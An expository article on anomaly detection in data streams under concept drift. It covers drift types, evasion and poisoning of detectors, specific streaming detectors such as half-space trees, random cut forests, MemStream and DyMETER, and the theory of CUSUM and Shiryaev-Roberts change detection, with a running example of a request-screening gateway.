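# Anomaly detection on streaming data under concept drift

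## Streams, drift, anomalies and attacks

Anomaly detection is the search for items that depart markedly from normal behaviour, such as a fraudulent payment, a failing pump or an attempted network break-in. An analyst with a finished data set can go over it as often as needed before deciding what counts as normal. On streaming data, a detector must judge each item as it arrives, while what counts as normal keeps changing.

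A gateway is a program that sits in front of an online service, such as a shop or a bank, and scores every incoming request before passing it on. If the service is a language model, the requests are prompts and the gateway is a safety classifier, a second model that screens the prompts for harmful content.

### From stream to score

The requests form a data stream, which is an ordered, open-ended sequence of items. The gateway must evaluate each item as it arrives. According to *A survey of streaming data anomaly detection in network security* (Zhou, 2025), a detector must process the data in a single pass, in order of arrival, and can store only a small part of them. It must also adapt as the stream evolves, and it can often produce only approximate results.

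Detectors therefore work on pieces of the stream. A batch is a group of consecutive items that the detector collects and processes together. With batches of 1,000, the gateway cannot act on the first request until the thousandth has arrived. A window is the set of most recent items on which the detector bases its current decision, and it can move forward one request at a time. Besides such sliding windows, Zhou lists landmark windows, which grow from a fixed starting point, fading windows, which give older items less weight, and tilted-time windows, which keep the recent past in more detail than the distant past. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), a larger window can hide distributions that smaller windows would reveal as distinct. For example, a ten-second burst can disappear in an average over an hour of gateway traffic.

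The reference is the data or model that represents normal behaviour, such as a stored week of traffic, a table of averages or a trained neural network. The detector compares each new item with the reference, computes an anomaly score that measures how far the item lies from it, and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that last month's requests averaged 8 kilobytes, with a standard deviation of 4. A request of 40 kilobytes lies eight standard deviations above the mean, so a gateway with a threshold of five flags it. Suppose the service then adds photo uploads, which raise the average to 30 kilobytes and the standard deviation to 10. Against a reference built from the new traffic, the same request scores one. *Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of payments, where large sums are typical in the holiday season but anomalous in routine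 periods, so a score that means "normal" at one time can mean "anomalous" at another.

Operators train a fixed detector once and leave it unchanged while it scores new items. An updating detector changes its model or reference as items arrive. Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, and some papers call the fixed kind "online" and the updating kind "streaming".

The 40-kilobyte request is a point anomaly, meaning that it is unusual on its own. Other anomalies exist only as sequences. For example, four thousand failed logins in an hour, each for a different account and all with the same password, are an attack, but no single request would get a high score because people often mistype their passwords. To detect such a sequence, the gateway has to score a batch or a window as a whole, or keep running counts across requests.

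### Concept drift

The term concept drift goes back to Schlimmer and Granger in 1986. It means a lasting change in the distribution that generates the data. Write X for the recorded features of a request (its size, its address, the hour, the program that sent it) and y for its label, here "harmless" or "hostile". Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call the joint distribution p(X, y) at a given time the concept. Drift has occurred between time 1 and time 2 if

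p₁(X, y) ≠ p₂(X, y).

The definition includes the word "lasting" because a disturbance of a few seconds would also satisfy the inequality. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call such singular random changes blips and say that a detector should ignore them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give an equivalent definition of drift, in which a stream is free of drift exactly when the data and their arrival time are statistically independent. If you can predict anything about a request from the hour it arrives, there is drift. The ordinary cycle of day and night therefore formally counts as drift, which is a nuisance for whoever runs the gateway.

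The joint distribution splits into two factors, p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X), and either can change. A change in p(X), the distribution of inputs, is usually called virtual drift. For example, requests may get shorter as more customers shop by phone. A change in p(y | X), the probability of each label for a given input, is called real drift. Suppose customers use the service's export function for their own records, and thieves discover that it also works on other people's accounts. If the thieves' exports replace about the same number of honest ones, the traffic looks the same as before, but a request that was almost surely harmless last week is now quite likely hostile.

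Without labels, a detector can register only changes in the inputs. Everything it computes, from the mean request size to the output of a neural network, is a function of X. If the inputs follow the same distribution before and after a change, so do all these quantities, and the change makes an alarm no more likely. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore limits the task to virtual drift and to mixtures in which both factors change. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans spanning 11 years. Altering only the relation between features and outcomes left all four monitored quantities exactly unchanged in every time window. This result follows from the set-up, because the monitors do not use the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a structural verification.

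Waiting for labels is often impractical. Solozobov reports that in fraud detection they arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision. Label-free methods instead rely on the two factors usually changing together, an assumption that *Time to Retrain?* (2024) states explicitly. These methods can also raise false alarms, because inputs can change without causing harm. Solozobov cites a case from deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

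Some authors reserve "concept drift" for the change in meaning and call the change in inputs "data drift", as *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) does for network attacks. The joint-distribution definition covers both.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, a new distribution replaces the old one at a single moment, as when a service moves its login page at midnight and every login request from then on has a new address. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist during a transition period. For example, when users replace an old client program with a new one over six weeks, each request comes from one program or the other, and the new program's share rises from zero to nearly all requests. In incremental drift, the stream passes through intermediate distributions that match neither the old one nor the new one.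 For example, the typical photo upload grows a little every month as phone cameras improve, and an ageing sensor reads slightly higher each week. In recurring drift, a distribution that the stream has shown before returns, as the holiday rush does every December.

Formulas distinguish gradual from incremental drift less clearly than verbal definitions do. Korycki and Krawczyk express incremental drift as a weighted average of the old and new distributions, with the weight α on the new one rising steadily from 0 to 1. But drawing an item from this average is the same as drawing it from the new distribution with probability α and from the old one otherwise, which is gradual drift. True intermediate states require the distribution itself to move, for example with its mean sliding from 8 kilobytes to 30. An experiment on "slow drift" may have tested either gradual or incremental drift.

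### Evasion and poisoning

All these changes could happen without anyone intending harm, but attackers add two more ways for a detector to go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates them by the stage of attack. In evasion, the attacker shapes an input at deployment so that a trained detector passes it, for instance by splitting a 40-kilobyte exploit into pieces of ordinary size. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the detector learns a wrong idea of normal. Researchers have demonstrated poisoning against detectors of network traffic anomalies, according to the taxonomy.

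The two stages overlap when a detector keeps updating. Every request the gateway accepts may enter the detector's reference data, so anyone who can send a request has some control over the training data. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poisoning by isolated items from poisoning by a whole invented concept. According to them, isolated bad items do not set off a false drift alarm but can impair adaptation to a real change. At low rates, an outlier filter may catch them. A coherent cluster of crafted items resembles a new kind of normal traffic. It gets past outlier filters and can make the detector adapt to behavior that no real user shows.

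Contamination occurs when anomalous or post-change items enter the reference and make later such items look normal. This can happen by accident, as a burst of faulty sensor readings can contaminate a reference as thoroughly as an attacker can.

### Delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the number of items, or the time, between a change or attack and the alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) defines its counterpart, the average run length, as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of that number. If the gateway handles two million requests a day and its average run length is one million, its operators should expect about two false alarms a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers.

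The two measures conflict because a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. In an illustration from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the delay is 60 samples, and trying to shorten it produces a false alarm at sample 112. A delay counted in samples means little without the arrival rate, since 60 samples take two months if a sensor reports daily and one second if it reports 60 times a second.

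Detection delay is also harder to measure when drift is slow, because a change that takes six weeks has no single starting moment. Cerqueira and colleagues measure the delay from the first item of the transition, but count the drift as missed only if no alarm comes within a set period after the transition ends. Other conventions are possible, and the choice can determine whether an alarm counts as prompt or late.

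### Three questions

An alarm can answer "yes" to quite different questions. Is this item odd? Has the stream changed? Is the change hostile? At the gateway the answers come apart:

| Event | Is the item odd? | Has the stream changed? | Is the change hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday rush | No: ordinary purchases, only more of them | Yes, as every December | No |
| New client program | Yes at first: no earlier request had its format | Yes, gradually, as users install it | No |
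| Password-guessing campaign from thousands of addresses | No: each request is a failed login like any other | Slightly: failed logins rise from 2 to 3 percent of traffic | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues stress that detecting an anomalous item is different from detecting a change in the stream. They argue that a shift from everyday to holiday payments changes what is normal and is not an anomaly, while a fraudulent payment hidden among the holiday purchases is one. A detector that only reports the change in December gives the bank no new information and does not identify the fraud.

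Hostility is the hardest of the three to identify from the data. A new client program and an attacker's new tool can both first appear as a small cluster of unfamiliar requests that grows daily. They differ in the purpose of the requests, which is part of y. The gateway does not have y, so it may need information from outside the stream, such as a release note from the developers or a customer complaint. Sensors pose a milder version of the same problem. Hinder and colleagues trace drift to the observed process, its environment or the sensor itself, and an operator who confuses these may replace a working sensor while a machine breaks down.

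Korycki and Krawczyk criticise existing drift detectors for measuring how far two distributions differ without analysing the content of the new items. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that genuine drift becomes increasingly present as the stream continues, while attacks tend to come periodically and make up a small part of the traffic. This is plausible for crude attacks, but a patient attacker has no reason to follow that pattern.

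The gateway's operators therefore risk missing attacks whether or not they let the detector update. Without updates, the gateway flags most of the traffic once the new client program spreads, and the staff raise the threshold or stop reading the alarms, either of which lets real attacks through. If the detector always updates, an attacker can gradually change what it accepts. As a simplified example, suppose the gateway passes any request up to a quarter larger than the largest one it accepted the day before, and Sunday's largest was 16 kilobytes. Monday's limit is then 20 kilobytes. The attacker sends a harmless request of exactly that size, which raises Tuesday's limit to 25, and does the same at each day's new limit. By Friday the limit is almost 49 kilobytes, so the gateway passes a 40-kilobyte exploit that would have raised an alarm on Monday. No request that week exceeded the limit,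 and an honest customer whose files grew at the same rate would have left the same record.

Mathematical proofs can establish what any detector could achieve against this dilemma if the stream meets the proof's assumptions. Researchers test particular detectors in controlled experiments, where they plant the drift or attack and so know when it began. Records of real traffic show what happens over months and years, but usually nobody knows for certain when the change began.

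## How detectors update themselves as data arrive

For each item, an updating detector scores the item against the reference, flags it if the score crosses the threshold, and then either adds it to the reference or leaves it out. The order matters because a detector that learns from an item before scoring it moves its reference toward that item, which makes the item look a little more normal than it should.

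Memory is finite, so a detector that keeps learning also has to forget. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. With a tumbling window, the detector scores against a completed window while it fills a second one, and swaps them when the second is full. With a sliding window, each new item or small batch replaces the oldest. With gradual ageing ("soft forgetting"), old items slowly lose influence. Suppose the gateway's window holds 1,000 requests. Just before a tumbling window switches, its reference describes requests that are 1,000 to 2,000 places back, whereas a sliding window always covers the last 1,000. If each new request instead multiplies all older weights by 0.999, a request 1,000 places back still has 37 percent of its original weight.

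Parrino and colleagues also distinguish numerical updates, which change the counts inside fixed boundaries, from structural updates, which change the boundaries themselves. An example of a structural update is in *Online Isolation Forest*, where a histogram bin splits once it has collected enough points. Structural updates can follow more complex changes but require more computation.

### Half-space trees

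Tan, Ting and Liu, in *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* (2011), build their trees before any data arrive. For each tree, they start with a range for every feature, pick a feature at random, cut its range at the midpoint, and repeat in both halves down to a fixed depth. The starting ranges are random, so different trees cut the same data in different places. For features scaled from 0 to 1, each range is s ± 2·max(s, 1 − s), with s drawn at random between 0 and 1.

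Every node holds two counts: r, the number of items from the reference window that passed through it, and l, the same number for the window now filling up. To score an item, the detector walks it down the tree until it reaches the bottom or a node with few reference items (by default, no more than a tenth of the window size). The score is

r × 2ᵏ,

where k is the depth of that node. Each level halves the volume, so the factor 2ᵏ makes counts at different depths comparable. The detector adds up the scores of all trees. A low total means an anomaly, the reverse of the usual convention.

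For example, a single tree of depth two can divide one feature, request size from 0 to 64 kilobytes, with a first cut at 32 and further cuts at 16 and 48. Each window holds eight requests, and those in the reference window are 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 22 kilobytes. A new request of 10 kilobytes falls in the lowest cell, which has six reference requests, and scores 6 × 2² = 24. A request of 40 kilobytes stops one level down, in the empty upper half, and scores 0 × 2¹ = 0. The gateway in this example flags every score below 4.

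Then the service adds photo uploads, and the next eight requests measure 6, 10, 28, 33, 36, 40, 41 and 52 kilobytes. The detector scores each request using the old counts and adds one to l at every node on the request's path. It flags the five requests above 32 kilobytes, though all of them are harmless. After the eighth request, it replaces r with l at every node and resets l to zero.

| Cell | Old count | Old score | New count | New score |
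|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 KB | 6 | 24 | 2 | 8 |
| 16–32 KB | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 32–48 KB | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 48–64 KB | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A 40-kilobyte request now scores 16 and passes, although no cut has moved. Five exploits of the same sizes would have had the same effect. Tan and colleagues say their method trains only on normal data, but the published procedure counts every item, flagged or not, so it depends on anomalies being rare.

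The default settings are 25 trees of depth 15 and windows of 250 items. With t trees of depth h, the average processing time per item is of order t(h + 1) and memory is of order t·2ʰ, both independent of the length of the stream. The defaults give about 1.6 million nodes. Because the structure is fixed, someone has to know the feature ranges in advance, and if all normal traffic moves into one cell, the tree cannot subdivide that cell.

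Tan and colleagues ran the same trees with and without updates and compared their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a stream of email connections followed by web connections, the AUC was 0.996 with updates and 0.387 without. The fixed trees did worse than guessing because they were trained on email traffic and then applied to web traffic. On two data sets with little or no drift, updating made no difference. The fixed trees were trained on only the first 250 items, so the comparison favours updating more than it would if they had been well trained.

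### Robust random cut forest

*Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a forest whose trees themselves change as data arrive. Each tree holds a sample of the stream. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a feature with probability proportional to the sample's range in that feature, cuts at a random point within the range, and repeats the process on both sides until every item has its own leaf. An item far from the rest tends to end up alone after a few cuts.

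To delete an item, the algorithm removes its leaf and the node directly above it, and the neighbouring branch moves up. To insert an item, the algorithm starts at the root, stretches the box around the sample to include the new item, and draws a random cut in the stretched box. If the cut separates the new item from all the others, the cut becomes a new node, with the new item on one side and the old tree on the other. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the new cut, keeps the existing one, and repeats the procedure on the side where the new item falls.

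Guha and colleagues prove that an updated tree has the same probability distribution as one built from scratch on the changed sample, so errors do not build up even over a million updates. The proof depends on choosing features with probability proportional to their ranges. In a three-point counterexample where every feature is equally likely to be chosen, deleting a point leaves one of the two possible cuts with probability near 3/4, whereas a tree built from scratch would give it probability 1/2. With d features, an update takes time of order d times the depth of the tree, and a tree over a sample S needs memory of order d·|S|.

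The anomaly score measures how much an item complicates the description of the others. Suppose an item sits alone on one side of a cut, with 200 items on the other. Removing it moves all 200 up one level, so its displacement is 200. If the item has a near-identical twin, removing it moves only the twin, and the displacement falls to 1. Guha and colleagues therefore also consider removing groups, divide the displacement by the size of the group, and take the largest result, which for the twins is 200/2 = 100. Each item in a cluster of 50 similar items would score 4. The correction handles duplicates well, but an attacker who sends enough copies can still dilute the score.

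How a random cut forest forgets old data depends on how it draws its sample. A uniform sample gives every past item the same chance of staying, whatever its age, while a recency-biased sample favours newer items. In their main test, Guha and colleagues used a bias toward the last two months on seven months of New York taxi data. The data were half-hourly passenger counts, and each point was a one-day window of 48 counts that moved forward half an hour at a time. The anomalies were holidays, the marathon, a parade and a blizzard. With about 1,000 points per tree, 77 percent of the forest's alarms were correct, and it caught 57 percent of the anomalous half-hours. For an isolation forest, a similar ensemble that picks features uniformly, the corresponding figures were 51 and 37 percent. Both methods found 80 percent of the events, but the random cut forest took about 7 hours on average to detect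 one and the isolation forest took 11. Because the labels cover whole days, the difference between these delays is more informative than either delay alone.

### MemStream

Both kinds of forest learn from every item they receive, whereas *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) learns only from items it has classified as normal. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that turns an item into a code and reconstructs the item from that code, trained on a small set of normal data. It also keeps a memory of N codes, and an item's anomaly score is the distance from its code to the nearest neighbours in that memory. The new code replaces the oldest one only if the score is below a limit β. The autoencoder does not change unless the operator retrains it.

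Parrino and colleagues class this as soft forgetting. The memory drops its oldest entry first, like a sliding window, but only when a new entry is added, so a memory of 256 codes may reach back much further than 256 items.

A larger memory causes fewer false alarms because a normal item is more likely to find a close match. It also retains outdated items, which can make a new anomaly look familiar. Bhatia and colleagues suggest keeping N below

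2σ√(d(1 + ε)) / α,

where σ is the spread of the data, d the number of features, α the distance the mean moves per item, and ε a margin that sets the certainty of the result. With 100 features, a spread of 1, a drift of 0.1 per item and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 245. Their proof shows that, for normally distributed data whose mean keeps moving away, an item arriving that much later falls outside the old cloud of data with a probability of at least 91 percent. It does not show that 245 gives the best detection. On the KDDCUP99 intrusion records, the AUC peaked at 0.980 with 256 codes and fell to 0.811 with 1,024. On NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the same records, it was still rising at 16,384 codes.

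MemStream had the highest AUC on 9 of 12 data sets against 11 other streaming detectors and took 55 seconds to process NSL-KDD. Bhatia and colleagues tuned N and β separately for each data set, which an operator without labelled anomalies could hardly do.

### IDK-S

In *IDK-S*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) aim to match the accuracy of full retraining with a fraction of the computation. Their detector draws a few items from the current window and puts a sphere around each, reaching to the nearest of the other drawn items. The spheres are therefore small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. The detector repeats the draw 100 times, each time checking which sphere a new item falls into and what share of the window falls into the same one. If the item is outside all the spheres, it gets zero for that round. The average share over all rounds is the item's normality score. This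 score is a kernel, a measure of similarity, between the item and the distribution of the whole window.

When the window slides, only the spheres whose centres have expired need replacing, and their new centres come from the new batch. In the experiments, the window held 2,048 items and moved by 100 at a time. With four spheres per round, each move replaced about 20 of 400 spheres. If ψ is the number of spheres per round, t the number of rounds, l the step and ω the window size, an update takes on the order of lψt operations, while full retraining takes on the order of ωψt. Both need memory on the order of ωd + ψtd + ωψt.

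Xu and colleagues prove that after each update, every possible set of centres has the same probability as it would after full retraining. The proof does not cover the radii, which depend on neighbouring centres that may have been replaced. On data without drift, updating still performed almost as well as retraining, with a mean AUC of 0.877 against 0.879, and took 14 seconds instead of 352.

Across 13 data sets, IDK-S reached a mean AUC of 0.876 in 27 seconds, while the next most accurate method took 432 seconds to reach 0.853. But Xu and colleagues shuffled 11 of the data sets before use, which removes any drift, so the results on those 11 only measure accuracy and speed without it. On the other two, which did contain drift, IDK-S and most of its competitors kept their accuracy when the change was gradual, but all the methods temporarily got much worse when it was sudden. IDK-S also updates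 on each batch before scoring it, so a burst of 100 similar anomalies would already make up 5 percent of the window used to score them.

### VAE++ESDD

Neural detectors raise further problems because retraining can take seconds and changes the scale of their errors. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026) run ten variational autoencoders, which represent each item as a probability distribution over possible codes. The anomaly score is the loss, which is high when a network reconstructs an item badly. Each network retrains at its own interval on its own window of 1,000 to 3,000 recent items. A shorter window lets a network adapt sooner but makes it less steady.

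After each round of training, a network resets its threshold to the mean plus one standard deviation of the losses in its window. If losses followed a bell curve, about 16 percent of normal items would exceed that threshold. The system flags an item if any of its ten networks does, which can only add to the false alarms. In a stream with 1 percent anomalies, there would be at least 16 false alarms for every true one. The main measure Li and colleagues use, the geometric mean of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal items passed, is barely affected by this imbalance. Anomalies in the window also raise the threshold. If normal losses average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 1.5. If 5 percent of the window is then anomalies with a loss of 10, the threshold rises to about 3.5, and anomalies with losses below that are missed.

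A second ensemble of ten detectors looks for drift. Each detector uses a rank test to compare the most recent losses with those in a reference window of about 200 items. A p-value below 0.01 triggers a warning, and the system starts to store incoming items. A p-value below 0.001 counts as a vote for an alarm. If all ten detectors vote for an alarm, the system discards its networks and trains new ones on the stored items. If no alarm follows within 100 items of the warning, the system discards the stored items and carries on.

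In two examples that Li and colleagues examine closely, performance dropped to zero between the drift and the alarm because the networks classified new normal items as anomalies. After the reset, performance returned to near its old level within two further rounds of training. The unanimous vote is meant to prevent unnecessary resets. With a single drift detector, one false alarm lowered performance by replacing well-trained networks with new ones that had seen little data.

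Using ten networks instead of one improved the geometric mean by about 13 percent on two data sets. Memory grew tenfold, to 0.4 megabytes for simple data and 42 megabytes for images. Scoring an item took about 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, and retraining after an alarm took six to nine seconds. The gateway receives two million requests a day, or about 23 a second, so it would need faster hardware or several machines.

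Li and colleagues write that their detector, which uses no labels, can also find drift that changes only which inputs count as anomalies. Without labels, a detector can find only changes in the inputs themselves, but their test streams include such changes. In one stream, normal points lie inside a circle and anomalies outside, until the two swap places. Since at least 99 percent of the points are normal, the swap moves nearly all the data from inside the circle to outside it.

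### DyMETER

DyMETER, a system proposed by Zhu and colleagues, mostly avoids retraining. An autoencoder learns from historical data and then stays fixed. A small second network estimates how far each new item departs from what the autoencoder has learned. If this uncertainty is low, the fixed autoencoder scores the item. If it is high, a hypernetwork (a network that produces parameters for another) takes the item as input and computes a shift in the autoencoder's parameters. The shifted autoencoder then scores the item, but the system does not save the shift. It retrains in the background only when uncertainty accumulates over a whole window or too much time has passed.

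The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error R with the uncertainty U:

A = R · exp(λU(r − R)),

where r is a reference error and λ sets the influence of uncertainty. The aim is to avoid punishing large errors in unfamiliar territory and to raise suspicion of small ones. With r = 1 and λU = 0.5, an error of 2 gives a score of 1.21 and an error of 0.5 gives 0.64. The formula has an awkward consequence, though. At a given uncertainty, the score rises only until R reaches 1/(λU), here 2, and then falls. An error of 6 gives 0.49, so a very strange item can look more normal than a slightly strange one unless λ is small enough for the errors that occur.

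DyMETER also updates its threshold, setting it at a high quantile of the scores in a window of recent items judged normal, for example the value that 99 percent of them stay below. According to Zhu and colleagues, this limits false alarms to the remaining 1 percent. But the window excludes normal items that the detector wrongly flagged, so even if the stream does not change, each complete refill cuts off another 1 percent of scores at the top. After ten refills, the detector would flag nearly 10 percent of normal items. A correction based on uncertain items near the threshold may offset this. Zhu and colleagues say that the correction raises the threshold to guard against missed anomalies, but a higher threshold flags fewer items.

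Scoring with the fixed autoencoder takes on the order of d·d_h·n operations for d features, a code of length d_h and n layers. A parameter shift adds a number of operations proportional to the size of the autoencoder, and recomputing the threshold over a window of W scores takes on the order of W log W. Zhu and colleagues report that DyMETER significantly outperforms existing methods on 23 data sets, 19 of them real. The type of drift is unknown for 15 of the real ones, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from adapting to drift.

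### The gate on learning

MemStream learns only from records that fall within its limit β. This keeps most anomalies out of the reference, but it can also prevent the detector from adapting when normal data change abruptly. Suppose the memory holds request sizes from 4 to 12 kilobytes, and the detector accepts anything within 3 kilobytes of a stored value. Overnight, photo uploads bring in normal requests of 30 kilobytes. The first upload is 18 kilobytes from the closest stored value, so the detector rejects it. The memory therefore does not change, and the detector rejects every later upload of that size too. If sizes had instead risen by a kilobyte a day, the detector would have accepted each step, as it would for the attacker who raises the gateway's limit a little each day.

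Bhatia and colleagues tested several values of the limit β on KDDCUP99, whose normal traffic drifts. The AUC was 0.980 with β = 1, but 0.938 with β = 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the same as when the memory was never updated. On NSL-KDD, they planted one anomaly in the memory at the start. With β = 1, similar anomalies could then enter too, and the AUC fell to 0.771. A lower β kept it at 0.933.

If the memory is already contaminated, Bhatia and colleagues suggest averaging the distances to the three nearest codes when computing the score, instead of using only the nearest. A single planted code is then not enough to make an anomaly look normal. With the generous limit, averaging raised the AUC from 0.771 to 0.888. But on KDDCUP99 without a planted anomaly, it lowered the AUC from 0.980 to 0.936, and they left it off in their main comparison.

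A detector can avoid the lock by treating a change in the whole stream differently from a single odd item. VAE++ESDD stores everything that arrives after a drift warning, including items it has just flagged, and trains on them if a drift alarm follows. DyMETER empties its threshold windows when it detects drift. Both would eventually accept the photo uploads as normal. But the rank test in VAE++ESDD compares only the sizes of the losses, and DyMETER's uncertainty measures only unfamiliarity. Many similar hostile requests can raise both the losses and the uncertainty, and the detector may then adopt the attack as its new reference.

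## What is proved about batch size and detection delay

Half-space trees collect 250 items before they renew their reference, and IDK-S moves its window 100 items at a time. No theorem determines these lengths. The strongest proofs about delay concern a simpler problem, quickest change detection, in which a stream of numbers follows one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. A detector has to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many false alarms before it. The numbers can be the anomaly scores of any detector, such as the gateway's.

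The problem comes from industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's control chart compares each measurement or batch with fixed limits and ignores earlier ones. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), efficient procedures appeared only in the 1950s and 1960s, after Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the sample size depends on the observations. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed carrying the evidence over from one measurement to the next.

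### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Let f₀ be the density of the scores before the change and f₁ the density afterwards. The likelihood ratio L(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x) is 2 for a score that is twice as likely after the change as before it. Page's procedure, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up the logarithms of these ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log L(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

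CUSUM raises an alarm when the total W reaches a threshold b. Before the change, log L is negative on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, log L is positive on average and the total climbs. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 0.5, log L(x) = 0.5x − 0.125. The scores 0.1, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.9 then give totals of 0, 0.475, 0.15 and 0.475. Without the floor at zero, a quiet month would build up a large negative total that an attack would have to cancel before causing an alarm.

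The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed in the 1960s, uses the ratios themselves:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) · L(Xₙ), with R₀ = 0.

The same four scores give 0.93, 3.10, 2.96 and 5.48. CUSUM uses only the most plausible starting point of the change, while R sums the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point.

This sum makes the false-alarm guarantee easy to prove. As long as nothing has changed, L averages exactly 1, so R grows by 1 per item on average. Rₙ − n is therefore a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game, and its average is zero under any stopping rule. The average number of items before an alarm thus equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least the threshold. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 items. The logarithm of that threshold gives CUSUM the same guarantee, because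 at any alarm e^W is one of the terms in R. Setting b = log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 is therefore always safe, though usually higher than necessary.

### In what sense they are optimal

No detector is fastest for every possible moment of change, so any claim of optimality needs a criterion. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst-case delay, which is the largest average delay over every possible moment of change and every possible history of scores before it. He proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this criterion, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as the average run length grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every average run length. If the scores are independent and f₀ and f₁ are known, no detector with the same average run length has a smaller worst-case delay.

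Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion measures the detection delay for the worst moment of change, averaged over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure stays within a constant of the best possible by this criterion. If the procedure starts from a specially chosen value instead of zero, the difference shrinks to zero as the average run length grows. Both results hold only in the limit. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives a bound for finite run lengths. For each permitted delay, it finds the longest average run length that any detector can achieve. The smallest delay at which this reaches the required run length is a lower bound on the delay of every detector.

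Moustakides later interpreted both criteria as the worst an adversary can do by choosing when the change happens. Lorden's delay is the worst case if the adversary can see the scores, and Pollak's is the worst case if the adversary knows only how well the detector performs. For CUSUM the two are equal, because the delay is longest when W is zero at the moment of change. An attacker who can read the gateway's running total can therefore do no better than wait until it is zero, which it often is anyway. However, the proof takes f₁ as given, while a real attacker also chooses what to send.

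On a gateway that runs for years, many false alarms may precede an attack, and operators investigate each one and reset the detector. The average detection delay in this situation may be a more relevant criterion. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) notes that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal by this criterion.

### The logarithmic rule

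The smallest possible delay is approximately

log(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀).

The logarithm is natural. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log L(X) when X comes from the new distribution. It measures the average evidence per item after the change. The CUSUM statistic must reach about log(average run length) and rises by an average of D per item, so it needs about log(average run length)/D items.

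No detector can do much better, by an argument that *Quickest Change Detection* attributes to Tze Leung Lai. If a detector's average run length is γ, there is some moment when the probability of a false alarm within the next m items is at most m/γ. A change at that moment makes those m items more likely by a factor of about e^(mD). It can therefore raise the probability of an alarm to at most about e^(mD) · m/γ, which is close to zero unless mD is nearly as large as log γ.

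For normal scores with unit variance and a mean shift of δ, D is δ²/2. By this rule, halving the shift quadruples the delay, whereas reducing false alarms from one per 10,000 items to one per 100 million only doubles it.

In the gateway's password-guessing campaign, failed logins rise from 2 to 3 percent of requests. Each request then provides 0.03 · log(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 · log(0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.0022 units of evidence. With an average run length of one million, the rule gives a detection delay of 13.8/0.0022, or about 6,200 requests, which takes four and a half minutes at 23 requests a second.

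The rule is a first approximation. For a shift of 0.5 and an average run length of 10,000, it gives 9.2/0.125 ≈ 74 items. A standard approximation for CUSUM that also accounts for jumps over the threshold gives about 49 items, because a threshold of about 6.6 is enough for that run length. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more precise formula that subtracts a constant, about 3 in this case, from the logarithm. The constant matters less as the run length grows.

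All these delays are averages, and single runs vary widely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* illustrates a run with a delay of 60 samples, where the mean moved by only 0.1 and the threshold was 2. The same approximation gives an average delay of about 250 samples for those settings.

CUSUM also needs an assumed shift size. If the gateway sets it to 0.5 and the true shift is 1, the delay is about 18 items instead of the 15 possible with correct tuning. If the true shift is 0.25, the delay is about 200 items instead of 150. For shifts below half the assumed size, the total no longer climbs on average, and alarms come mostly by chance. A generalized likelihood ratio test avoids the choice by trying every shift size and starting point and keeping the best fit. It usually has to recompute the whole statistic for each item, so practical versions use only a limited window of recent items.

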